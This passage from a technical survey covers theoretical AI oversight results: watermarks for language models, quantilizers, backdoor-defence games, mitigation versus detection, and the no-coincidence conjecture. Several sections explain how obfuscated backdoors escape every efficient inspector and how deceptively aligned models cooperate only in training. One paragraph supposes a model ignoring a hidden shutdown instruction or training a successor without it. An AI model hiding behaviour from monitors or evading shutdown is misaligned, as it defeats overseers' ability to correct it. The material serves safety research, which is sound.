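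For these two levels, Dwork and colleagues show that a circuit of size O(s/ε²) can make the forecasts if every test has size at most s. The size bound for oracle access is far larger. If a test makes m queries to the program, the repaired program may have to contain m copies of the old one, so its size can grow by a factor of m with every repair, reaching s·m^(O(1/ε²)). With code access, the bound is doubly exponential in 1/ε².

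Some of this extra computation seems unavoidable. A test with oracle access can use the program's answers to easier questions to check its answers to harder ones. For example, it can check a claim about how many groups of five mutually linked points a network contains by asking about groups of four. Dwork and colleagues build a chain of such tests. If counting these groups is as hard as experts believe, any program that passes the tests must do much more computation than any single test does. Dwork and colleagues conclude that people who audit risk forecasts, such as those used in American courts, should be able to query the program and not just inspect its past forecasts.

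A program can pass every efficient test and still give every patient the wrong probability of survival. Suppose a pseudorandom function of each patient's record determines who survives. A forecast of 1/2 for every patient then passes the tests, although each record already determined the outcome. Dwork and colleagues acknowledge that their method can produce an incorrect model whose errors no efficient inspection can detect.

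The guarantee is also an average over the population, so with ε = 0.01, the forecasts can be completely wrong for a group that makes up half a per cent of patients. The definition also assumes that the forecasts do not affect the outcomes. If doctors treat patients differently because of a forecast, the program has to match a new set of outcomes.

### Watermarks that no efficient reader can notice

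A watermark is a hidden pattern in AI-written text that a detector with a secret key can find. Early watermarks for language models made some words more likely than others, which could lower the quality of the writing. Christ, Gunn and Zamir (2023), in *Undetectable Watermarks for Language Models*, require that nobody without the key can tell the marked model from the original. For every PPT tester D,

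|Pr[D^(Model, Model) = 1] − Pr[D^(Model, Marked) = 1]| is negligible,

where D may send any prompts it likes to both of its oracles. This covers every measure of quality that a user could compute efficiently without the key, because a noticeable drop in any of them would tell the two models apart. Christ and colleagues prove that if one-way functions exist, every language model has such a watermark.

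A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, choosing each at random according to probabilities it computes. If the tokens are written in binary, the model can choose each bit by drawing a random number u between 0 and 1 and writing a 1 if u ≤ p, where p is the probability of a 1. The marked model does the same but computes u with a pseudorandom function F and a secret key.

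The detector does not have the prompt, so it cannot compute the probabilities, but it can recompute every u. It gives each bit a score of ln(1/u) if the bit is 1 and ln(1/(1 − u)) if it is 0. In text written without the key, the average score is exactly 1. In marked text, 1s tend to occur where u is small and 0s where u is large, which raises the average to 1 + ln 2 × (the entropy of the bit). This average is 1.69 if 0 and 1 were equally likely, but only 1.06 if one of them had a probability of 99 per cent.

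If the model used the same values of u in every response, a tester would notice the repetition, so each response needs its own label r, from which the model computes u = F_k(r, j) for the j-th bit. The detector must recover r from the text alone. Christ and colleagues have the model write the beginning of each response with true randomness until it has used n random bits, and then use that beginning as r. The detector tries every possible beginning of the text as r.

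The reduction closely follows the one for the encryption scheme built from a pseudorandom function. B answers D's prompts by running the model and taking each u from its oracle. If the oracle is truly random, D sees exactly the original model's distribution unless two responses begin with the same r. Any particular r has a probability of at most 2^-n, so for t responses,

Adv(D) ≤ Adv_PRF(B) + t²/2^(n+1).

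This guarantee has the same form as the direct bound for encrypting t messages. It holds with any pseudorandom function, so the 2026 results on structured lattices do not affect it. Goldwasser and Vaikuntanathan list both watermarks and encryption among the things cryptographers can build from pseudorandom functions.

### Why the text needs enough randomness

A model that always gives the same answer to a prompt leaves no room for a watermark. Christ and colleagues measure the room in a response by its empirical entropy, which is −log_2 of the probability that the model would write it. A response with probability 1/1,024 has 10 bits. They show that if a scheme watermarks a noticeable share of responses with at most t bits, a tester can detect the watermark by repeating a prompt often enough to estimate how frequent each such response is. The number of repetitions is exponential in t, so responses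 with high entropy are safe from this attack.

High average entropy does not guarantee that an undetectable watermarking scheme can mark most of a model's answers. Suppose a model returns an empty answer 99 per cent of the time and a very long random string otherwise. Its average entropy is high, but no such scheme can mark more than about 1 per cent of its answers.

The limit on the tester's computing power is also necessary, as it is for pseudorandom generators, because a tester with unlimited time can collect a moderate number of responses and check every key against them.

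The detection theorem is weak because it guarantees finding the mark in a response of L bits only if the response's entropy is at least about 5.8·n·√L. For n = 128, even completely random text would have to be about 546,000 bits long, or some 32,000 tokens at 17 bits per token. The length requirement is this high mainly because the detector's threshold is 128 standard deviations above the average score of unmarked text, far higher than necessary. A designer could lower the threshold to find marks in much shorter texts without changing what a tester sees.

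Later work considers people who edit or imitate marked text. Golowich and Moitra (2024) look for undetectable marks that survive when an adversary inserts, deletes or replaces a constant fraction of the text. *Watermarks for Language Models via Probabilistic Automata* (2025) defines undetectability in terms of an attacker's advantage in an IND-CPA game, like the one for encryption, and finds that several well-known earlier watermarks do not meet this definition. It also describes a scheme that is undetectable, under certain conditions, if a sparse version of learning parity with noise is hard. This is the problem of solving equations between bits when some of the equations are wrong and each involves only a few unknowns. *Unforgeable Watermarks for Language Models via Robust Signatures* (2026) addresses forgery, where someone tries to pass off other text as the model's.

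Christ and colleagues also prove that, under certain assumptions about access to the model, no undetectable watermark is completely unremovable. Vaikuntanathan's *Cryptography and AI* lists as an open problem whether unremovable watermarks of any kind exist.

The watermark leaves the model's conduct as it was. If the original model gives dangerous answers, the marked one gives them just as often.

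### Choosing at random from the best actions

Quantilizers, which Jessica Taylor proposed in 2015, do concern conduct. They address the problem in Christiano's camera story, that the highest-scoring plan may only look good. A quantilizer needs a score U and a trusted probability distribution γ over actions, such as those a person might take in the same situation. It sorts the actions by score and draws one at random from the top fraction q of γ. With q = 1 it imitates the person, and as q shrinks it comes closer to always choosing the highest-scoring action the person might take.

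The safety bound takes only a few lines to prove. Let Q(a) be the probability that the quantilizer chooses action a. Actions in the top fraction keep their relative probabilities, which the quantilizer scales up by 1/q so that they add up to 1. All other actions get probability zero, except that an action on the boundary may get part of its scaled probability. So for every action,

Q(a) ≤ γ(a)/q.

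Now let c be any cost function that is never negative. Multiplying both sides by c(a) and adding up over all actions gives

E_Q[c] = Σ Q(a)·c(a) ≤ (1/q)·Σ γ(a)·c(a) = E_γ[c]/q.

The expected cost of the quantilizer's action is at most 1/q times that of an action from the trusted distribution. To apply this to disasters, let the cost c be 1 for a disastrous action and 0 for any other. If people cause a disaster with one action in a million, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 does so with probability at most 10^-6/0.01 = 10^-4. A system that always picks the highest-scoring action would cause a disaster every time if the disastrous action scored highest.

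The proof does not require evaluating the cost function c, so the bound holds even for harms that nobody has thought of or that no one could write a program to recognise. This avoids the problem that harm has no formal test. However, somebody still has to know that the trusted distribution seldom causes such harm.

According to *New paper* (2015), the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's announcement of Taylor's work, quantilizers are optimal among strategies with this kind of guarantee. If a strategy chooses some action more than 1/q times as often as γ does, a cost function that puts all the cost on that action breaks the bound. Among strategies that stay within this limit, the quantilizer has the highest expected score, because it gives the highest-scoring actions as much probability as the limit allows.

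For moderate q, a developer can get the same bound by drawing N actions from γ and taking the best. Each action a is then chosen with probability at most N·γ(a), so N = 100 gives the same factor of 100 as q = 0.01. This takes a lot of computation when good actions are rare, since reaching the best millionth of the distribution requires about a million samples per decision.

### Repeated actions and the trusted distribution

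The bound applies to a single choice. If a quantilizer has a 10^-4 probability of causing a disaster with each action, the probability that it causes at least one in 10,000 actions is about 63 per cent. The probability is about 1 per cent for 10,000 actions drawn independently from the trusted distribution.

The guarantee is weaker for harm that requires several steps. Suppose a disaster takes three particular moves in a row, and a person makes each of them 1 per cent of the time, independently. A person then causes the disaster with probability 10^-6. But if each move makes up the top 1 per cent by score, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 makes all three with certainty. Over T steps, a quantilizer can make a disaster up to (1/q)^T times as likely as a person would.

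Quantilizing once over complete plans restores the factor of 1/q, but the system can then do only about as well as the best of 100 complete plans that a person might have followed. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* extends quantilizing to Markov decision processes, a standard model of decisions made in sequence, and gives a polynomial-time algorithm. It generalises the case of repeated choices under the assumption that costs are independent.

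The bound also depends on γ. If people cause a disaster once in a thousand actions, the bound for q = 0.01 is 10 per cent. Confirming with 95 per cent confidence that the rate is at most one in a million takes about three million observed actions without a disaster. Those actions must come from the situations in which the system will operate.

*How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) examines the requirement that costs are never negative. Hidden effects can be good as well as bad, and a person's hidden successes might balance occasional hidden disasters. A quantilizer could then lose the successes and keep the disasters. Carey extends the guarantee to cases where the hidden benefits are bounded. If neither benefits nor harms are bounded, only pure imitation has a guarantee.

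Carey also tested quantilizers on three games in which the score they received differed from the real goal. In one, a pinball program that maximised its score trapped the ball between two bumpers, where it could bounce for ever. The quantilizers did better than score maximisers in all three games. They did substantially better than plain imitation in only one game, and only at q = 0.01, and somewhat worse in the other two. The pinball game, where they had little success, was the only one that met the theorem's conditions. In practice, a quantilizer learns γ from a limited number of examples and only approximates the right probabilities, and the theorem does not account for either source of error.

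*Quantilizers and Generative Models* suggests building a quantilizer by asking a generative model for the kind of actions that score highly. The quantilizer bound holds if the model conditions exactly on an event of probability q, but a trained model may produce something else when asked for unusually good actions. A reply in the newsletter of the research organisation Forethought says that how to train a quantilizer is an open problem.

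### Statistics and conduct

| Result | What "every" covers | Subject | Hardness assumption | What people still have to trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dwork and colleagues | Tests in a chosen class | Statistics of forecasts | None for the construction | The population stays the same |
| Christ and colleagues | PPT testers without the key | Statistics of text | One-way functions exist | The original model |
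| Taylor's quantilizers | Non-negative cost functions | Conduct | None | The trusted distribution |

Only the watermark needs a hardness assumption, because it relies on a secret key that a tester with unlimited time could find. The forecasting algorithm corrects whatever its tests detect, and the quantilizer's bound compares probabilities directly, so neither depends on a secret.

A real quantilizer would probably use a trained imitation of people as its trusted distribution, so it would also need a statistical guarantee. If no test in some class can distinguish the imitation's actions from people's with an advantage above ε, and the class includes a test for harm, then the imitation causes harm at most ε more often than people do. If people cause harm with one action in a million, the quantilizer's rate is at most (10^-6 + ε)/q. For q = 0.01, an ε of 0.01 gives a bound above 1, which guarantees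 nothing, while an ε of 10^-6 gives 2 × 10^-4. But the limit on the number of repairs at that smaller ε is about 300 billion, even for simple yes-or-no forecasts. The argument also requires an efficient test for harm, which the quantilizer's own bound did not.

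## When computational hardness works against the overseer

A secret key lets a developer hide a watermark from every efficient reader. The overseer is also limited to efficient computation, and under standard cryptographic assumptions a model can contain behaviour that no efficient inspector will find. Obfuscated arguments cause a similar problem in debate.

How much computational hardness limits an overseer depends on the task. Searching a finished model for anything wrong is harder than judging a single input as it arrives, when a monitor can still stop the model from acting. *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) studies the easier task as a game between an attacker and a defender.

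### A game with a random trigger

A backdoor is a change that makes a program behave differently on a secret input, called the trigger. In the game, programs are functions that take n bits and output 0 or 1. They belong to a class F that both sides know, such as decision trees up to a certain size.

1. The attacker picks a probability distribution D over inputs and an original function f from F.
2. A random draw from D fixes the trigger x*.
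3. The attacker, who now knows x*, picks another function f* from F. It must differ from f on x*, but on at most a fraction ε of inputs drawn from D.
4. A fair coin decides whether the defender receives f with a fresh random input, or f* with x*. The defender can read the function's complete description and must tell which case it is.

The class is ε-defendable with confidence 1 − δ if some defence wins with probability at least 1 − δ against every attacker, including attackers who know the defence.

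The order of the moves matters. Suppose the attacker could choose f after seeing the trigger x*, and F contained the functions that output 1 on exactly one input. The attacker could make f output 1 only on x* and f* output 1 only on another random input. In both cases the defender would see a function that outputs 1 at a single random place, together with an unrelated random input, and could only guess which function it had been given.

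If the defender has unlimited computing time, the outcome depends on ε and on the VC dimension of F, which measures how varied the functions in F are. It is the size of the largest set of inputs on which the functions in F produce every possible pattern of 0s and 1s. For example, the functions that output 1 for numbers at or above some threshold and 0 below it have VC dimension 1. They can give a single number either label, but they can never give the smaller of two numbers a 1 and the larger a 0.

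If F has VC dimension d, the best possible confidence is 1 − Θ(dε), where Θ hides constant factors, or 1/2 if that is larger. To achieve this, the defender labels about 1/(5ε) random inputs with the suspicious function, learns from them, and predicts the label of the input it has to judge. A sample of this size has at least about a four in five chance of missing every point where f and f* differ, so the defender usually learns what f would have done even when it holds f*. It repeats this with fresh samples, takes a majority vote, and raises the alarm if the vote disagrees with the function's output. For d = 100 and ε = 10^-6, each sample contains about 200,000 inputs, and with enough repetitions the defender wins about 99.85 per cent of the time.

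The attacker can win once ε reaches about 1/d. It chooses d inputs on which F contains every pattern of labels and makes D uniform over them. Changing only the trigger's label then affects just a fraction 1/d of inputs, and the resulting function is also in F and looks as ordinary as the original.

### Defenders with limited time

The learning method in this defence can take exponential time, so Christiano and colleagues also ask when a polynomial-time defence exists for ε below some inverse polynomial. If an efficient algorithm can learn every function in F from random examples, it can replace the slow method, and the defence then runs in polynomial time.

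The converse fails, at least in the random oracle model. No efficient algorithm can learn a class of random functions, but any two functions in the class differ on about half of all inputs, so the attacker cannot find an f* that differs from f only rarely. This example is contrived. Decision trees are a more natural case in which defence is faster than learning. A decision tree reads one input bit at a time and follows the branch for that bit's value until it reaches a leaf, which holds the output. If inputs are uniformly random, the defender only has to count how many bits the tree reads on the given input.

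Suppose the trees have at most 1,000 leaves and ε is at most 2^-40. A random input reaches any given leaf at depth 20 or more with probability at most 2^-20, so the probability that it ends at any such leaf is at most 1,000/2^20, or about 0.1 per cent. Suppose the trigger reaches depth j in f and depth k in f*. The two functions also disagree on every input that matches the trigger on the bits examined along both paths. These inputs make up at least a fraction 2^-(j+k) of all inputs, and the functions can differ on at most a fraction ε, so j + k is at least 40. Because the trigger is random, j is almost always below 20, and k must then be above 20. A defender who raises the alarm at depth 20 or more therefore wins over 99.9 per cent of the time, without running the tree on any other input.

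No such shortcut exists for the class of all polynomial-size circuits if one-way functions and indistinguishability obfuscation both exist. An indistinguishability obfuscator is an efficient algorithm that scrambles a program without changing what it computes. If two programs of the same size compute the same thing, no efficient test can tell their scrambled versions apart. Under these assumptions, Christiano and colleagues prove that no polynomial-time defender can do noticeably better than a coin toss. The proof is a reduction in which the defender takes the adversary's usual role, so any defender who won would break one of the assumptions. Refuting an assumption would remove this proof of impossibility, but would not by itself give the overseer a working method of inspection.

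It is less clear how far such results extend to ordinary machine learning. Aaronson mentions that other researchers found technical problems in an influential 2022 paper on undetectable backdoors in certain kinds of model. Aaronson also points out that developers could use this kind of hardness to hide a shutdown instruction that even the model could not find in its own weights. But an undetectable backdoor can still be removable. The model could ignore anything that resembled a shutdown instruction, or train a successor that lacked the backdoor.

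### Where the analogy with deception fails

Christiano and colleagues study backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment, in which a model cooperates only when it detects signs that it is in training. In this analogy, D is the training data, f is a fully cooperative model, f* is the deceptive one, and x* is an input on which f* does not cooperate.

They attribute the flaw to the random trigger. When a deceptive model stops cooperating depends on its architecture and training data, not on a random choice. The voting defence may work only because fresh samples tend to avoid a random trigger. It also trains new models by a process similar to the one that produced the deception, so the new models may be deceptive too. The encouraging theorem for unlimited defenders is therefore weak evidence about deceptive models.

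The impossibility theorem is also hard to apply. Ordinary training is unlikely to produce a program with the exact structure the proof needs, although trained networks are already hard for people to read. A developer also knows things the defender in the game does not, including the training data and the whole course of training. In the proof, the defender could find the trigger if it had the secret key the attacker used to build f*.

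Christiano and colleagues have more hope for defences that examine how a function reaches its answer, as the depth check does for trees. If a monitor could recognise the mechanism by which a model detects whether it is in training, it should not matter whether the trigger was random. But they have few examples of such defences, and Thomas Read found an obstacle to a simple one, which looks for gates in unusual states. Two logical formulas can differ on only one of 2^n inputs even though, on random inputs, every gate in the altered formula receives every combination of values at least one time in eight. A monitor of this kind would therefore fail to detect the alteration.

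### Answering a bad input without recognising it

An overseer that cannot recognise a harmful input may still be able to answer it safely. Gluch and Goldwasser (2025), in *A Cryptographic Perspective on Mitigation vs. Detection in Machine Learning*, compare the two tasks. In their setting, an honest trainer produces a model f and may keep some information private. An efficient attacker studies f and sends back a batch of inputs, and the defender may flag the batch as suspicious. Defence by detection requires three things, each with probability at least 1 − δ up to a negligible amount:

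- Correctness: f is wrong on at most a fraction ε of ordinary inputs.
- Completeness: the defender does not flag ordinary batches.
- Soundness: for any batch from an efficient attacker, f is wrong on at most a fraction ε of it or the defender flags it.

In defence by mitigation, the defender supplies its own answers, and soundness applies to those answers instead of f's.

For classification, where each input has one right label, a task has a detector exactly when it has a mitigator. A detector becomes a mitigator by returning f's labels along with its flag. To turn a mitigator into a detector, the defender compares the mitigator's labels with f's and flags the batch if they disagree on more than a fraction 4ε of it. On ordinary batches both are nearly always right, so they nearly always agree. This comparison is useless for poems or plans, because two good answers to the same request usually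 differ.

Gluch and Goldwasser construct an artificial task of this second sort in which mitigation is possible but detection is not, assuming certain advanced cryptographic tools exist. Its questions have levels of difficulty, and a valid answer to a question at level k is itself a question at level k + √k or higher. A model trained on K examples can answer questions up to about level K. The attacker feeds the model its own answers until it reaches a question the model cannot answer, then encrypts that question to look like an ordinary encrypted one. No efficient detector can identify it, even with far more examples than the attacker has. But the defender can train on about √K fresh examples and answer the question with the resulting, slightly stronger model. For K = 1,000,000, that is on the order of 1,000 extra examples.

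This defence needs an honest trainer and a supply of correct answers, and the overseer of a very capable model may have neither. However, Gluch and Goldwasser also cite a 2024 result by Goldwasser, Shafer and others, in which mitigation works even if the trainer planted a backdoor, as long as the correct answers follow a simple enough rule. Suppose the correct function f is linear in arithmetic modulo a prime, so that f(x) = f(x + r) − f(r) for every r. To answer a suspicious input x, the defender picks r at random, queries the model on x + r and on r, and subtracts the second answer from the first. Each query on its own is uniformly random, so if the model is wrong on 1 per cent of inputs, the result is right with probability at least 98 per cent. This holds for every x, including a backdoor trigger, though the defender does not learn whether x was a trigger.

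### The cost of agreeing on many objectives

Some limits on oversight do not depend on computing power. Nayebi models alignment as a conversation among N agents, some human and some AI, about M objectives. The agents start with different beliefs and exchange messages until, for every objective, their estimates of its value differ by at most ε with probability above 1 − δ.

Nayebi proves that for some objectives, this takes at least on the order of M·N²·log(1/ε) bits, even if all the agents are perfectly rational and have unlimited computing power. In the proof for two agents, each gets a random number, and the objective depends on the sum. If one agent sends t bits, there are 2^t possible messages, and the chance that the estimates end up within ε of each other is at most 2ε·2^t. For that chance to be at least 1 − δ, t must be at least log_2((1 − δ)/(2ε)), which means at least 6 bits for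 ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05. M unrelated objectives need M times as many bits.

In the February 2025 version, the proof then multiplies by the number of pairs of agents, which counts the same bits several times. In the proof's own example, the agents could pass a running total from one to the next and then send everyone the result, which takes about 2N short messages. The argument therefore supports the claim that the number of bits exchanged grows with N, but not that it grows with N².

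*Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment*, the later conference version, concludes that once M or N is large enough, no amount of computing power or rationality can avoid this communication overhead. The overhead is modest unless M or N is enormous. For two agents and a million unrelated objectives, the bound is 6 million bits, which is less than a megabyte. The bound becomes prohibitive if there is a separate objective for each of, say, 2^100 situations, but people's values are probably not so unrelated, since one principle can settle many cases. Nayebi also gives much larger figures, including one proportional to the number of possible states of the world, but these are upper limits on what particular protocols need and do not show that every protocol is that slow.

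### Rare properties that nobody planted

The impossibility theorem for circuits involves an attacker who deliberately hides something. Ordinary training has no such attacker, though it may select models that adapt to their tests. Even without one, a model could have a dangerous or reassuring property for reasons that no efficient inspector can find.

The mathematician Timothy Gowers has proposed that an outrageous coincidence in mathematics always has a reason. In *A computational no-coincidence principle*, the Alignment Research Center, a small non-profit that tries to explain mathematically how neural networks behave, turns this into a conjecture about circuits. The conjecture concerns reversible circuits, which map 3n bits to 3n bits through gates that can all be undone. A circuit C has property P(C) if no input ending in n zeros gives an output ending in n zeros.

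A random circuit is very unlikely to have this property by chance. There are 2^(2n) inputs that end in n zeros, and each gives such an output with probability about 2^-n. The chance that none of them does is roughly e^(−2^n), which for n = 10 is about 10^-445. Some circuits do have the property for a clear reason, such as the circuit that flips every bit. The conjecture is that there is always a reason, in the sense that some polynomial-time verifier V reads a circuit C and a short explanation π and meets two conditions:

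- For every circuit with property P, V accepts some explanation of polynomial length.
- For 99 per cent of random circuits, V accepts no explanation.

If the conjecture required 100 per cent instead of 99, it would be equivalent to NP = coNP, the claim that every true statement of the form "no such input exists" has a short proof. Most theorists doubt that claim. The 1 per cent allowance lets the verifier accept good evidence that falls short of proof. *Amplifying the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture* adds that, under an extra assumption, a slightly weakened form of the conjecture implies arbitrarily stronger versions of itself.

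The Center first tried a simpler property, that the circuit outputs 1 on every input. But a verifier could test this without an explanation, by running the circuit on a few random inputs. Such sampling provides almost no evidence about P(C), because for n = 100 a random input violates the property with probability about 2^-100.

Obfuscation alone does not refute the conjecture. If someone scrambles a circuit that has the property, the explanation can include the original circuit and the random choices used to scramble it. The verifier can then repeat the scrambling and check that it gets the same result. But the conjecture only requires that an explanation exists, and finding one might take exponential time.

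### What the weights reveal

Aaronson asks what an inspector can learn from a network's weights in polynomial time, beyond what queries to the network would reveal. In the worst case, cryptography can hide some of this information. Even deciding whether any input makes a network output 1 is NP-hard.

The neural network version of the conjecture concerns a network with 2n input bits and n numerical outputs, where an all-negative output represents a catastrophe. If a catastrophic input exists, anyone can prove it by showing that input. The conjecture is that when no such input exists, there is also a short explanation that distinguishes this network from 99 per cent of networks with random weights. Aaronson is sceptical and suspects that a network that happens to have this property will usually have it for an inscrutable reason.

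Dunbar and Aaronson (2025), in *Wide Neural Networks as a Baseline for the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture*, work out which networks the question makes sense for. In a deep random network with the common activation function ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, different inputs produce almost identical outputs. If one output is not all negative, probably none is, so the property is no coincidence. They prove that outputs become nearly independent exactly when the activation function is nonlinear and averages zero on normally distributed inputs. The function tanh meets this condition, and so does ReLU if 1/√(2π), about 0.4, is subtracted from its output. The result requires width to grow very fast with depth, typically exponentially. It also concerns random weights, so it helps to pose the question for trained networks but does not answer it.

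Dunbar and Aaronson would take a proof of the conjecture as evidence that rare behaviour leaves detectable structure, and a refutation as evidence that inscrutable circuits can be common. The second inference is weaker because the conjecture requires an explanation for every circuit with the property. A few strange circuits could therefore refute it, even if training never produced anything like them. The Alignment Research Center says a refutation might still lead it to change its research direction.

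### Keeping a record of training

A developer can observe training as well as inspect the finished weights. In *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, a researcher at the Alignment Research Center accepts that obfuscation would make analysis of finished weights hopeless in the worst case. ARC therefore plans to record each piece of structure as it forms during training. An estimator would use this record to calculate how often the model would cause a catastrophe, without waiting for one to appear in tests, and developers would then train the model to lower the estimate.

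The Center already has an algorithm that estimates the average output of a simple type of random network more efficiently than running the network on random inputs. Trained networks are harder, because the algorithm has to account for the structure that training added. The researcher admits that the group does not yet fully understand any non-trivial problem of this kind, and would regard continued failure as a serious warning.

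A full record of training is enormous, so Eric Neyman of the Center asked whether a short digest could replace it. Aaronson offers a possible counterexample based on RSA. Let N be the product of two secret primes p and q, let the training record be a very long number x, and let the model be b^x mod N for a fixed b. Anyone who has x can compute c^x mod N for any other c, which seems infeasible from the model alone. The remainder of x after division by (p − 1)(q − 1) is a short digest that would be enough for this. But nobody knows how to compute that digest, or any other that works as well, without factoring N. If trained models resembled this example, developers would have to keep the whole record.

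### Training, restricted classes and checkable designs

An impossibility theorem for all polynomial-size circuits shows that some circuits defeat every efficient inspector, but it doesn't show that training produces such circuits. Trained models might be easy cases for inspection, as dense random graphs are for three-colouring. Finding out whether they are requires studying actual training runs.

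Restricting the class of models can also change whether an efficient defence exists. Decision trees have a fast defence and linear functions can be corrected at random points, but the class of all circuits has no efficient defence. Christiano and colleagues leave open whether an intermediate class, circuits of polynomial size and logarithmic depth, has one. Under a standard assumption, no efficient algorithm can learn this class, so a defence would have to do something other than relearn the function.

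The overseer can also refuse any model that it cannot check. The developer must then choose a design that can be checked, such as a self-proving model, which proves to a fixed verifier that each answer is correct. This overseer avoids the hardness of inspecting arbitrary programs but may have to reject models that are both safe and useful. No known class of fully checkable models includes any as capable as today's largest networks.
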